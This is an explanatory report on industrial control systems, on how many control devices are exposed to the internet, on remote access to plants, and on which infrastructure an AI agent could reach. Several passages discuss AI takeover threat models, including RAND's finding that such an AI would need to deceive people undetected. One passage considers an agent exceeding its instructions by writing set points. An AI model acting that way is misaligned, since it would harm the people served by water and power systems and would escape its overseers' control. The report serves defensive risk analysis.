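# Which infrastructure can be operated over networks, and what an AI agent could reach

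## How a software command reaches the physical world

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, such as pumps, circuit breakers, railway signals and office heating. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs an industrial process, from the sensors to the operators' screens.

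Early OT was isolated. It used specialised hardware and its makers' own protocols, and had little in common with office computing. Owners later moved to standard computers and network protocols, partly to give business systems access to production data and to let staff work on equipment remotely. NIST says the newer systems have "significantly less isolation" than older ones. Some water utilities, for example, moved over several decades from manual work on site to on-site automation and then to remote operation, though some small American utilities still run everything by hand.

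A control surface is any point at which a command changes something in the world, such as a pump setting, a bank payment or a route in a telephone network.

### One command, from a kitchen table to a pump

Suppose an operator at a water utility is at home and wants a storage tank to stay a little fuller overnight. The operator's laptop opens an encrypted connection over the internet to the utility's remote access service, which asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (Tang, Marron and colleagues, 2026) recommends that this connection end in a protected segment of the network rather than reach the pump directly. It also recommends that each user be able to reach only the equipment their job requires, and that the utility log what users do.

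An intermediary relays the session from the protected segment to the supervisory system, which engineers usually call SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). SCADA consists of the software and screens that operators use to watch and direct many controllers. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls this relay a brokered connection, in which the person outside connects to the broker and never directly to the equipment.

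The operator finds the tank on the screen and raises its target level, called the set point, from, say, 3 metres to 3.5. The supervisory server sends the new number by radio, telephone line or fibre to a programmable logic controller (PLC) at the pump station. A PLC is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps and valves.

The PLC now compares the new target with the level reported by the tank's sensor. Because the level is too low, the PLC starts the pump motor, which is the command's first physical effect. The motor is an actuator, meaning a part that acts on the process. The sensor keeps measuring as the water rises, and the PLC stops the pump at 3.5 metres. The sensor, controller and actuator form a control loop, and according to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes. Meanwhile, the supervisory server polls the station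 at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and the operator at home sees the reported level rise.

The operator changes a target, and the programmable logic controller (PLC) makes the adjustments locally. This lets a station keep regulating its tank without an instruction for every adjustment. It also means that the operator knows the tank's state only through a sensor and a screen, so a false reading would mislead them.

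Some hazardous processes, such as those in chemical plants and refineries, also have a safety system with its own sensors and logic. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a set limit. Engineers historically kept these systems physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some newer designs let the two communicate. Tang and colleagues warn that remote access to a safety system could let an intruder create unsafe conditions as well as control the process, so a utility should weigh that risk before connecting one.

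A scheduling program could send the same set point without a person typing it, through an API, which is an interface that lets one program send requests or commands to another. Controllers also send signals to each other, as when a PLC at one pumping station signals a PLC at the next over a telephone company's lines. The definition of remote access that Tang and colleagues use covers connections by a user or "a process acting on behalf of a user", and an AI agent fits that description.

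### The layered plant network

The Purdue model is the usual way to describe a plant's network. It sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, still treat it as the widely accepted framework in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT).

| Level | What sits there | In the water example |
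|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motor |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC at the pump station |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or area | Supervisory server, operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Database of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, email, planning |

Many designs put a buffer segment, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the business levels and the plant. The operator's connection from home ended in a DMZ. NIST advises owners to set their firewalls so that only neighbouring levels can connect, which would stop an office computer at Level 4 from sending anything directly to a PLC at Level 1.

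A one-way gateway is a stricter option. This hardware lets data leave a protected network but lets nothing in, and its physical design fixes the direction, so nobody can reverse it by changing a setting. With such a gateway between Levels 2 and 3, the business side can monitor the pumps but cannot send them commands.

Real plants don't always follow this design advice. NIST notes that actual systems may be hybrids. The UK NCSC warns that the edge of an OT network can be hard to find, since an unsecured radio link may provide a way in without appearing on any diagram. Some equipment can also be managed through a vendor cloud, an online service that the manufacturer or its customers use to manage equipment already installed. Commands sent this way may bypass the upper levels of the owner's network altogether. CISA and ASD's ACSC observe that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may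 need an internet connection to work.

### Four degrees of reachability

A system is network-reachable if it can receive commands over a network. That covers some very different situations.

Some equipment, known as exposed devices, accepts connections directly from the public internet, sometimes with only a basic password protecting its controls. New Zealand NCSC's *Preventing unintentional OT exposure* (2025) contrasts this with secure remote access, which is possible but requires a defensible network design and continuing attention. Researchers can count exposed devices from outside, although a few of the systems that respond are honeypots, decoys that imitate real devices to observe intruders.

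The tank in the example is reachable with a login: an outsider must get through a gateway or an account system before sending it a command. Vendor clouds and online banking are also reachable this way.

Other equipment takes commands only from machines on the organisation's own network. How much protection this gives depends on who can control those machines. If an office computer can command the supervisory server, and someone abroad can operate the office computer, then the server is two steps away from the internet. The UK NCSC's definition of exposure covers this case because it counts access from adjacent networks as well as external ones.

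Equipment is isolated when no network path carries commands to it from outside its own system. The owner may have left an air gap, meaning no outside network connection at all, or installed a one-way gateway. Either way, someone has to go to the site to change anything. Tang and colleagues list isolation as a real option for water utilities, some of which require staff and contractors to come on site for every operational task.

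How reachable a device is can change within a day. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that owners switch connections on only when they need them, so a pump might be reachable with a login while a contractor diagnoses a fault, and an hour later be reachable only from inside the network.

How reachable a control surface is tells an observer little about what a command could do there. For that, three more questions are useful.

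Some network connections let software read data from a plant but not change anything in it. For example, the UK NCSC suggests that a plant copy its stored readings to a server in the DMZ and let business software query the copy through an API. A fault in that software might mislead a manager, but the software cannot move a valve. Much of the equipment that companies describe as connected is connected only in this read-only way.

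The size of a command's effect depends on which level of the control network it reaches and how many people the owner serves. One programmable logic controller (PLC) may run one station, while the supervisory system above it directs dozens. Even at the same level, the same kind of command can affect a city or a trailer park, because owners vary widely in size. According to the 2024 figures in Tang and colleagues, 447 very large systems serve 46.7% of the people on American community water systems, and 26,897 very small ones serve 1.4%.

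Some effects of a command are harder to undo than others. Another command can restore the tank's old target, but it can't repair a burnt-out motor, and a bank may be unable to recall a payment once the money has moved on. Industrial processes are also hard to stop and restart, and NIST notes that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. How well a site copes depends largely on whether staff can keep it running by hand. The UK's NCSC asks owners whether they have a clear, tested procedure for this.

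### AI agents and the three ways they get access

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that uses tools to pursue a task over several steps. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to search documents or add up figures. An action tool lets the agent change something outside itself, such as by sending an email, placing an order or, with the right connection, writing a set point. Developers often supply tools through an MCP server, a program that offers them to agents through a common open standard called the Model Context Protocol. The number of such tools is growing.

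An agent that holds an operator's login can do what the operator did in the water example. The supervisory system may not be able to distinguish the agent from the operator, which is one reason CISA and ASD's ACSC want owners to give an AI system its own identity in the logs. The agencies report that large language models typically work at Levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models are used at lower levels. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. They also write that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

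Evidence about agents and infrastructure comes from three different situations, and a safeguard that works in one may be useless in another.

An owner may deliberately give an agent a login to save labour or react faster. The account's permissions then limit what the agent can do, as do any human gates, which are steps that a person must approve or carry out.

An intruder may instead direct the agent. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, tell governments to expect malicious actors to use AI in cyberattacks, although they consider the timing and exact capabilities unknown. In this case, the logins and the layers of the network are the defence, and the intruder's success depends on how well the agent gets past them.

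An agent may also exceed its instructions with no intruder involved. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risk from unintended failures rises as AI becomes embedded in essential services, and calls for emergency plans for cases where people lose control of a system. Permissions matter most in this situation, because an agent told only to read tank levels can still write set points if its account allows it.

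### Why catastrophic-risk researchers ask about reach

The Federation of American Scientists' briefing book *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) describes risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and its vulnerabilities include complex systems that depend on digital technology. An AI's ability to reach machinery belongs under vulnerability, because a hostile or badly mistaken AI can do little direct damage to machinery it cannot command.

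*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the think tank RAND, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It examines nuclear war, engineered pathogens and the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases, and concludes that an AI would need four capabilities in all three. One is the "ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems", meaning physical equipment under computer control (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). The AI would also need the objective of causing extinction, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it without being detected, and the ability to survive without human maintainers.

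In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, states the requirement about physical systems more strongly. He writes that the AI would have to gain control of the systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals. These are a much narrower target than infrastructure in general, since an AI able to adjust every water pump in a country would still not control either.

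RAND's findings also differ by scenario. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It could not settle whether AI could do so with pathogens, and did not rule it out. It judged the greenhouse gases a true extinction threat but could not see clearly what AI would contribute. Vermeer adds that none of these outcomes could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to bring about, though he thinks it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The team deliberately excluded anything short of extinction, even the collapse of society, so its conclusions are no reason to discount a long blackout or a month without clean water, the harms that access to ordinary infrastructure could most directly cause.

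Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes RAND's framing and argues that the loss of control is itself the danger. An AI that ruled over people could order some of them to kill the others or to build weapons for it, and it would have as much time as it wanted. If so, direct access to machines matters less than RAND implies, because people would do the physical work. RAND's own pathogen scenario partly supports this, since the AI there needs either human helpers or generally capable robots. But the objection assumes that the AI has already won control and doesn't explain how, which could conceivably be by taking over power or water supplies.

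Maintenance is the harder limit. The RAND team expected the infrastructure that AI runs on to shut down once enough people had died. Network access doesn't change that, because a command that starts a pump can't replace its worn bearings.

A later RAND exercise assumed that an AI controlled robots, drones, and the control systems of water and power supplies. How far real water works and power plants would allow this is an empirical question. Researchers have most often measured the most visible part of it, the equipment that can be reached directly from the public internet.

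## How exposed industrial devices are counted

IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanning company to contact every one repeatedly. When a device at an address accepts a connection, the scanner sends it a message in an industrial protocol, a set of rules that controllers and supervisory systems use to communicate. A controller that supports the protocol sends back a recognisable reply, sometimes with its make and model. The company stores the reply with the address and the date, and later counts the addresses.

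The total covers exposed devices, which any AI agent with internet access can contact. A device that replies may still reject commands from an unknown sender.

Many addresses accept a connection on a port that an industrial protocol normally uses, but most of them are running something else. Counting only the addresses that complete the protocol's handshake therefore gives a much smaller total. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) got about 23 times as many addresses when they counted open ports as when they counted completed handshakes.

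Even a careful survey counts addresses rather than machines. Several machines behind a router can share one address, and Mladenov and colleagues found 388 industrial devices at addresses that also belonged to email servers. They looked at a few of these addresses and found the email and web servers of industrial plants.

### Totals from 179 to 1.77 million

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), an annual report from an American scanning company, found that about 134,000 hosts (addresses with something running on them) exposed industrial services in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. Umbelino's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) reports higher counts from the security company Bitsight, with about 170,000 addresses a month through most of 2025 on 13 protocols, or about 180,000 on 15.

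*Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) counted 68,243 devices by searching Shodan, a commercial search engine for scan results. *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*, from Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, counted only 179. Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory jointly counted 19.6 million devices and services at 1.77 million addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*.

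| Source | Period | What the researchers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks and partners, in Help Net Security | 2024 | Addresses with operational technology, broadly defined | 1.77 million |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Different addresses per month, 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Different addresses per month, 13 protocols | About 170,000 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | January 2025 | Addresses in one snapshot of Censys data, 17 protocols, decoys included | 156,630 |
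| Censys | Early 2026 | Average number of hosts with industrial services and tools | About 134,000 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Published 2025 | Devices listed by Shodan, 15 protocols | 68,243 |
| Comparitech | Undated | Replies to its own scan, one protocol, strict filtering | 179 |

Much of the difference between counts comes from how each organisation defines an industrial device. In April 2024, the scanning services Shadowserver, Shodan and Censys showed 61,700, 111,100 and 237,200 devices respectively (Kopriva, *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, 2024). When Kopriva limited the Censys search to devices that answered in one of the common industrial protocols, its total dropped to 106,200.

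The Palo Alto figure of 19.6 million devices and services uses an even wider definition. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* says the data include remote access services and a large share of building management platforms. The partners also report that the total was 332% more than in 2023. No other survey shows similar growth, so a good part of it probably comes from their software being able to recognise more services.

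Totals also depend on whether services or hosts are counted, because one host can run several services. Censys' press release *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) gives the number of services, while the company's figure of 129,000 for the same year is for hosts.

Scanners also differ in how many devices they find. For Modbus, the most common industrial protocol, Kopriva got 54,770 devices from Censys, 33,036 from Shodan and about 6,300 from Shadowserver. Rodda and Mavroudis attribute part of Shodan's shortfall to its lack of a direct search for many industrial protocols. They had to search for each protocol's typical traits instead, which missed devices with an unusual set-up. Mladenov and colleagues add that Shodan checks fewer channels than Censys, and less often.

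Comparitech's count of 179 exposed Modbus devices can't be a world total. The company's internet scan got 311 replies, and it excluded 132 that might have come from decoys or cloud services. Mladenov and colleagues, using Censys data from January 2025, counted about 42,700 Modbus devices that were probably real. Strict filtering can't account for the gap, because Comparitech's scan got too few replies even before filtering. Comparitech offers no explanation, but some networks may have blocked the scan. Large scanning companies scan from many places at once, partly to get around such blocking.

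Counts differ even for a single manufacturer's controllers. After attacks on American water systems in July 2026, companies published counts of one make that ranged from 1,610 to 4,148. Some covered the whole world and others only the United States. Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* attributes the differences to unstated choices of method, not to errors in the counts.

### Taking out the decoys

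A good honeypot gives a scanner the same reply as a real controller. In April 2024, Kopriva noted that Censys had labelled only 307 of the 106,200 devices in his count as honeypots, and he suspected the true number was much higher.

To estimate how many exposed devices are decoys, Mladenov and colleagues took six snapshots of Censys' raw data between January 2024 and January 2025, covering 17 protocols and about 150,000 addresses around the world. They had high confidence that an address was a decoy if its reply matched the fingerprint of known honeypot software. They had medium confidence if the address belonged to a hosting company, since a pump controller is unlikely to be in a data centre, or if it ran an implausible number of services. Weaker signs, such as a university network, gave them low confidence. Some decoys were easy to spot, such as a group of 22 addresses that offered industrial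 protocols alongside Bitcoin, databases and hundreds of web pages.

The team tested the method on two of its own honeypots, and it identified both. A large energy company in Northern Europe confirmed that one suspected real device was genuine and that staff had exposed it by accident. A Dutch research network confirmed that four suspected honeypots were decoys set up by security researchers.

About 15% of the addresses looked like honeypots in April 2024, and about 25% did in January 2025. A change that large can hide a trend in the number of real devices. For example, if the raw count had stayed at 150,000, the number of real devices would have fallen by 12%, from 127,500 (85% of the total) to 112,500 (75%).

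The raw count actually rose:

| Snapshot | All addresses | Suspected honeypots | Probably real |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 125,902 | 15,685 | 110,217 |
| March 2024 | 134,056 | 15,587 | 118,469 |
| April 2024 | 139,876 | 20,342 | 119,534 |
| August 2024 | 130,683 | 20,812 | 109,871 |
| October 2024 | 136,783 | 28,840 | 107,943 |
| January 2025 | 156,630 | 39,866 | 116,764 |

Over the full year, the raw count grew by 24% and the number of probably real devices by 6%. From April 2024 to January 2025, the raw count grew by 12%, while the number of probably real devices fell by 2%. Mladenov and colleagues' figures for that number go up and down with no clear direction, although they write that it rose continuously.

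Subtracting 25% from Bitsight's total to account for honeypots would be a mistake. Nearly all the honeypots that appeared after April 2024 imitate one protocol, which engineers use for debugging and Bitsight doesn't include among its 15. Suspected honeypots on that protocol rose from about 6,300 to 26,200, while the number of others hardly changed.

Every survey still contains some decoys, known as honeypots. The method of Mladenov and colleagues would count a honeypot as real if it offered a single service and sat on an ordinary company network. Bitsight removes the honeypots it knows about, but Umbelino accepts that others remain. Rodda and Mavroudis treat the number of honeypots labelled by Shodan as a minimum. Austin, of Censys, writes in an abstract for the security conference LABScon that many of the hosts in such counts belong to laboratories and have no connection to a power grid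 or water supply.

### Changing addresses and missing owners

Internet providers often change a customer's IP address, so the same controller can appear in the data under different addresses over time. Of the addresses that Mladenov and colleagues recorded in January 2024 as probably belonging to real devices, only 68% appeared again in April. The number of devices on each provider's network barely changed, so they concluded that most of the missing devices had moved to new addresses.

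At that pace, roughly a tenth of the addresses change in a month. A month-long count will therefore include some controllers twice and be perhaps a tenth higher than a single-day count, which would explain some of the gap between Bitsight's and Censys's counts. A year-long count would be far more inflated, so Umbelino, who used yearly totals to compare countries in Bitsight's previous report, has switched to monthly averages.

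The addresses change partly because of where the equipment is. Censys (2026) found that about 70% of exposed industrial hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, and that this share was stable over two and a half years. Pump houses, substations and remote wells often have no staff and no wired connection, so the owner or a contractor installs a mobile modem. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one American mobile carrier's network holds 10% of all the exposed industrial hosts that Censys finds, and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens.

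Owners of exposed devices on mobile networks are hard to warn because the public registration record for a mobile address names the carrier, which doesn't control how, for example, a water utility sets up its controller. Sometimes the utility doesn't know about the connection. CISA has warned that modems installed by vendors or contractors may be missing from an owner's records and routine security scans.

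Mladenov and colleagues tried sending warnings anyway. The Northern European energy company fixed its exposed device with help from the national response team. A Dutch internet provider, told of 246 exposed systems on its network, replied that its security team would consider informing the customers. Four German industrial plants hadn't answered after 90 days, and their controllers were still online. There were too many owners to contact one by one, so the researchers began preparing lists for national response teams to pass on. Umbelino wants internet providers to do more of this work, since they know who their customers are.

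Finding the owner of an exposed device may not be enough to get it fixed. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) describes two scans of French maritime organisations, in March and November 2026. Before the second scan, the researchers emailed a report to some of the organisations. Those that received it had fixed 23 of 44 serious problems (52%), and the rest had fixed 19 of 35 (54%). The problems were not specific to industrial equipment, and with numbers this small the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also sent the report only once, with no follow-up and no backing from an authority. Censys still considers notification effective when someone can identify the owner.

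### Europe's falling share

North America has about 38% of the exposed hosts in Censys' data. The United States alone has 32%, or more than 40,000. Turkey is second, with fewer than 10,000.

Europe's share fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. Applied to the world totals, those percentages give about 47,000 hosts in 2024 and 43,000 in 2026, so the number of hosts in Europe fell too. France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of the decline in share. Censys mentions European cybersecurity law, including the NIS2 directive on essential services, as one possible factor, but cautions that the data can't establish the cause.

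That caution is reasonable because an EU-wide law might be expected to have a broader effect, although governments may enforce it unevenly. The count would also drop if a carrier moved its customers behind shared addresses, even if no one had secured a device. The best evidence that owners did secure devices comes from Belgium, where Bitsight saw exposure fall on most protocols during 2025. Umbelino thinks the pattern fits a targeted effort by owners, though exposure on a building automation protocol rose by 80% in the same country.

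Asia's share rose from 22% to 25%, but preliminary figures showed a larger increase. In July 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reported Censys' preliminary world total as 138,000, with 27% in Asia. Censys then reinspected the hosts, decided that some were probably not industrial devices, and cut the total to 134,000. The rounded figures suggest that most of the removed hosts were in Asia. The correction also removed nearly half of the apparent worldwide growth since 2024.

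National totals of exposed devices are a poor measure of how careful the devices' owners are, because nobody knows how many industrial devices each country has. Umbelino uses industrial energy consumption as a rough substitute for that number. The United Kingdom has about 2,600 exposed addresses and Portugal about 1,100, but Portugal has considerably more per unit of industrial energy use.

### What scanners miss

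A scanner gets no industrial reply from a controller behind a login, such as the one in the water utility example. It can't reach equipment on a private network or equipment that takes commands through a vendor cloud. Network operators can also ask scanning companies to exclude their networks, and most companies comply. Scans of IPv6, the newer addressing system, are still patchy because it has too many addresses to try one by one.

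Scans also miss devices behind shared addresses. Mladenov and colleagues counted only 4,402 exposed hosts in China, despite its vast industrial sector. They found no sign that China's national firewall blocks industrial protocols. They think a more likely explanation is a shortage of addresses, which leads carriers to put many customers behind each one.

Scanners miss some industrial traffic that crosses the public internet. For example, a firewall may accept commands only from the address of the owner's control room and ignore all others. *Assessing the use of insecure ICS protocols via IXP network traffic analysis* instead sampled traffic at an internet exchange, a site where networks connect to one another, and could identify legitimate industrial communication that a search of Shodan would miss.

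Surveys that scan only for industrial protocols can miss operators' screens, which often run as ordinary web pages or remote desktops. Austin points out that intruders used such screens in attacks on American water systems.

The totals also combine equipment of very different importance. Comparitech's 179 devices included energy meters as well as controllers that switch motors. The company traced one device to a national railway and two to national power grids.

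### Is exposure growing?

Kopriva found that Censys's and Shodan's counts of exposed industrial devices each rose by about 30,000 between May 2021 and April 2024, to 106,200 and 111,100 respectively. Most of the rise in Shodan's count came soon after May 2021, and the count then hovered around 100,000.

The counts have changed little since 2024. Censys' increase of about 4% is barely larger than the correction it made in August 2026 and smaller than the swings between Mladenov and colleagues' snapshots, so the number of exposed devices may have grown slowly or not at all. Bitsight had expected its 13-protocol count to pass 200,000 a month in 2025, but the count peaked in January and stayed near 170,000 for the rest of the year.

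Newer controllers often come with a built-in web server, file transfer, remote login or a messaging service that sends data to the cloud. Bitsight tracks these added services separately, and Umbelino reports that the number of addresses offering them rose slowly through 2025 while the main count stayed flat. Pogorelec reports that more than 80% of the industrial hosts in Censys' data also run an ordinary IT service. A person or program may therefore be able to reach the equipment without knowing any industrial protocol.

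The count of exposed devices can also stay flat while remote control grows rapidly. When a utility takes a pump off the open internet and puts it behind a login, the count falls by one, but an operator can still run the pump from home.

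## Remote operation of factories, water works and power plants

Operators connect their plants to networks partly because many sites have no staff. A water company may have dozens of pump stations, wells and reservoirs spread over a county. A few people in one control room can watch them all and change a set point in seconds instead of driving to the site.

Manufacturers' support is another reason to connect a plant. A factory may depend on a compressor that only its maker's engineers fully understand, and they may work in another country. If they can log in, they can diagnose a fault the same day and sometimes fix it without travelling. In 2026 the SANS Institute, an American organisation that trains security staff, asked 696 industrial practitioners what would happen if their main automation vendor disappeared. 10% said they could carry on indefinitely, and 58% said they would be down within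 a year (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). That dependence presumably involves spare parts and software licences as well as remote support.

Owners also want data from their plants. The UK NCSC lists real-time analysis and predictive maintenance among the benefits of connection. Predictive maintenance uses readings such as vibration and temperature to estimate when a part will fail, so staff can replace it beforehand. Billing and planning systems use plant data too. None of these uses requires the ability to change anything in the plant.

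Remote access also lets one expert cover several sites, which helps when experts are scarce. In the 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create a severe risk. A third were deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*).

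Once a company has centralised control, it may find it hard to go back. Only 15% of the practitioners said they could run critical processes safely by hand for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34% said they partly could, and 40% didn't know. Zorz contrasts this with security chiefs, all of whom expected their plants to keep running if intruders took over the company's IT. But the two groups answered different questions. A plant can lose its office network and still have its control room, and the 62% of chiefs who were counting on manual control expected to need it only temporarily. The sample of chiefs was also smaller.

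### What each route permits

Remote support tends to give the person outside the plant the most control. *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*, by the American industrial security company Dragos, notes that a vendor's connection may begin outside the plant network and lead to engineering workstations or control servers. Engineers use an engineering workstation to write a controller's program and load it onto the controller. Someone at that workstation can change the program itself, whereas an operator at a supervisory screen can normally change only the values that the program's designers made adjustable, such as a tank's target level.

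The UK NCSC recommends that owners route these sessions through one well-protected gateway for all outside companies, instead of a separate connection for each. Owners can also record sessions or have an employee approve each one as it happens, which is a human gate. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), the previous SANS survey, found that no more than 13% of 330 respondents had fully introduced live approval, and no more than 13% had fully introduced session recording.

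The mobile modem at an unstaffed pump station usually sends out readings and receives set points, so it has to allow remote changes to the station's settings. If the owner rents a private network from the mobile carrier, normally only the owner's machines can reach the station. If the modem uses an ordinary internet connection with no further protection, the station may become one of the exposed devices counted by companies that scan the internet.

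Many cloud services only collect and display readings, while others let a manufacturer update software or change settings. The UK agency advises owners to have equipment inside the plant start every connection, so that the plant's firewall can refuse all connections from outside. Once a device in the plant has connected to a cloud service, the service can still send commands back over that connection, unless the owner has installed something like a one-way gateway.

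Office networks connect to plant networks mostly to read production data, and in a well-designed plant the office software reads a copy of that data. But Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81% of the reports it wrote for clients in 2025. Where separation is poor, an office computer may be able to command industrial equipment, even though the owner connected the networks only to share data.

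### How common remote access is

There are few good figures for the share of plants with remote access, and even fewer for the share that accept changes from outside. One reason is that many owners don't know what remote access their plants have. In Christopher's survey, 31% of respondents had no formal central list of their active remote access points, or no list at all.

Of the reports that the security company Dragos wrote for clients in 2025, 49% included a serious finding about remote access. A plant generally needs remote access to have a problem with it, so roughly half is a minimum for the share of those reports that involved remote access. The true share is probably well above that, because the 49% leaves out plants whose remote access was well run. Dragos' clients may differ from other companies in either direction, because some hire a security firm out of caution and others after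 something has gone wrong.

The security vendor Forescout found that only 13% of operational technology (OT) network segments were fully isolated, and that industrial devices often shared a segment with other company equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). However, a controller that shares a segment with office printers may still be unreachable from the internet.

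The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry's standards body for the American power grid, reviewed more than 1,000 organisations. Its data showed that access by manufacturers and service companies was widespread and poorly controlled at lower-risk sites, according to *NERC CIP 003 9 What Now Response Requirements Part 3* by ABS Group, a consultancy that advises companies on NERC's rules.

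Surveys of cloud use are less informative about industrial networks than they look. Christopher's survey asked about ordinary IT networks as well as industrial ones, so a company that keeps only its email in the cloud would count as a user. Only 17% of respondents said they used no cloud services, and the other 83% either used them or weren't sure.

The SANS surveys are also a limited guide to plants in general. Security companies sponsor them, and the respondents work in or near industrial security, so a small water utility with no security staff is unlikely to have taken part. In 2025, 183 of the 330 respondents came from organisations with headquarters in the United States, and 16% worked in the information technology sector.

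This evidence suggests that remote access is normal among the larger industrial companies that take part in surveys and hire consultants. It isn't enough to estimate what percentage of all plants have remote access, or at what percentage an outsider with a login could change the process.

### The trend since 2020

Remote access grew quickly in 2020, when companies needed to keep plants running during the pandemic. By late 2021, remote access services were the most common external route into industrial systems in reported incidents, as Security Magazine noted. Many of the arrangements improvised in 2020 were still in place five years later, according to the SANS Institute.

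Since then, companies have spent heavily to make remote access safer. About 45% of Christopher's respondents had introduced or significantly expanded secure remote access platforms in the previous 12 months, and 40% planned to invest in them over the following one to two years. Only asset inventories, which list the equipment a company has, attracted more of the recent spending. Some of these platforms will have replaced older connections, so the figures are evidence of continued demand for remote access but don't measure how many more plants became reachable.

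Owners' assessments are a weak guide to whether the protection works. In its 2023 survey, the SANS Institute found that companies strongly believed their networks were properly divided, but their practices, including how they logged remote access, often didn't justify that confidence.

In the 2025 survey, about 73 of 330 respondents (22%) had suffered an incident, and half of those reported unauthorised access by an outsider. This finding is the source of a widely repeated claim that half of industrial incidents begin with remote access. Some of the outsiders may have got in through an infected email or a stolen office password rather than a vendor's connection, so the survey doesn't show that all of these incidents began with remote access to the plant.

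### Controllers that run as ordinary software

A traditional PLC is a separate box with its own processor. Some manufacturers now sell soft or virtual PLCs, which are software that runs on an ordinary industrial computer or server. Siemens sells one, and Audi uses virtual PLCs in car-body production at its Neckarsulm site.

When controllers run as software on a server, the sensors and motors stay on the factory floor and exchange signals with the server over the plant's network. A control loop may need a response within milliseconds, so the server has to reserve processing time for each controller. Engineers can copy, update or restart a controller without going to the machine, and one server can replace many hardware controllers.

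Anyone who administers the server can therefore affect every controller it runs. Running controllers on a server can also remove a physical safeguard. Many hardware PLCs have a key switch that blocks new programs until someone turns it by hand. A controller on a server has no such switch, so its protection depends on accounts and network settings.

### AI that advises and AI that acts

Plants seem to use AI mostly to detect problems rather than to run equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists examples for each level of a plant, some established and some only potential. At the supervisory level, models detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. At the site level, they predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. A few uses are closer to control, such as the small pre-trained models that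 some modern controllers run to balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. Muncaster reports that among companies using AI or automation to make up for staff shortages, the most common investment is threat and anomaly detection, at 42%.

AI has also controlled industrial equipment directly, and two of the best-documented cases are several years old. The first involved the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described a system that recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. Operators found that this took too much effort. In 2018, Google and DeepMind announced a version that applied the settings automatically.

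Every five minutes, the newer system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would save the most within a set of safety limits. The AI ran in the cloud and sent its instructions to the data centre's local control system, which checked them against its own limits before carrying them out. The designers also kept the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment could handle. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to its conventional automatic rules. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

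Google's experience shows how a requirement for human approval can be dropped for ordinary reasons. Approving each recommendation was tedious, and the people who did it were among those who wanted more automation. People could still intervene, but that protects the equipment only if someone notices a problem in time.

The second case is a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a Japanese chemical plant. In 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced that an AI had controlled the column for 35 days in a row. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't handle the process well. The AI set the valves directly, and had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible. It controlled only the column, not the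 rest of the plant. In 2023, Yokogawa announced that the plant had adopted the system for regular use.

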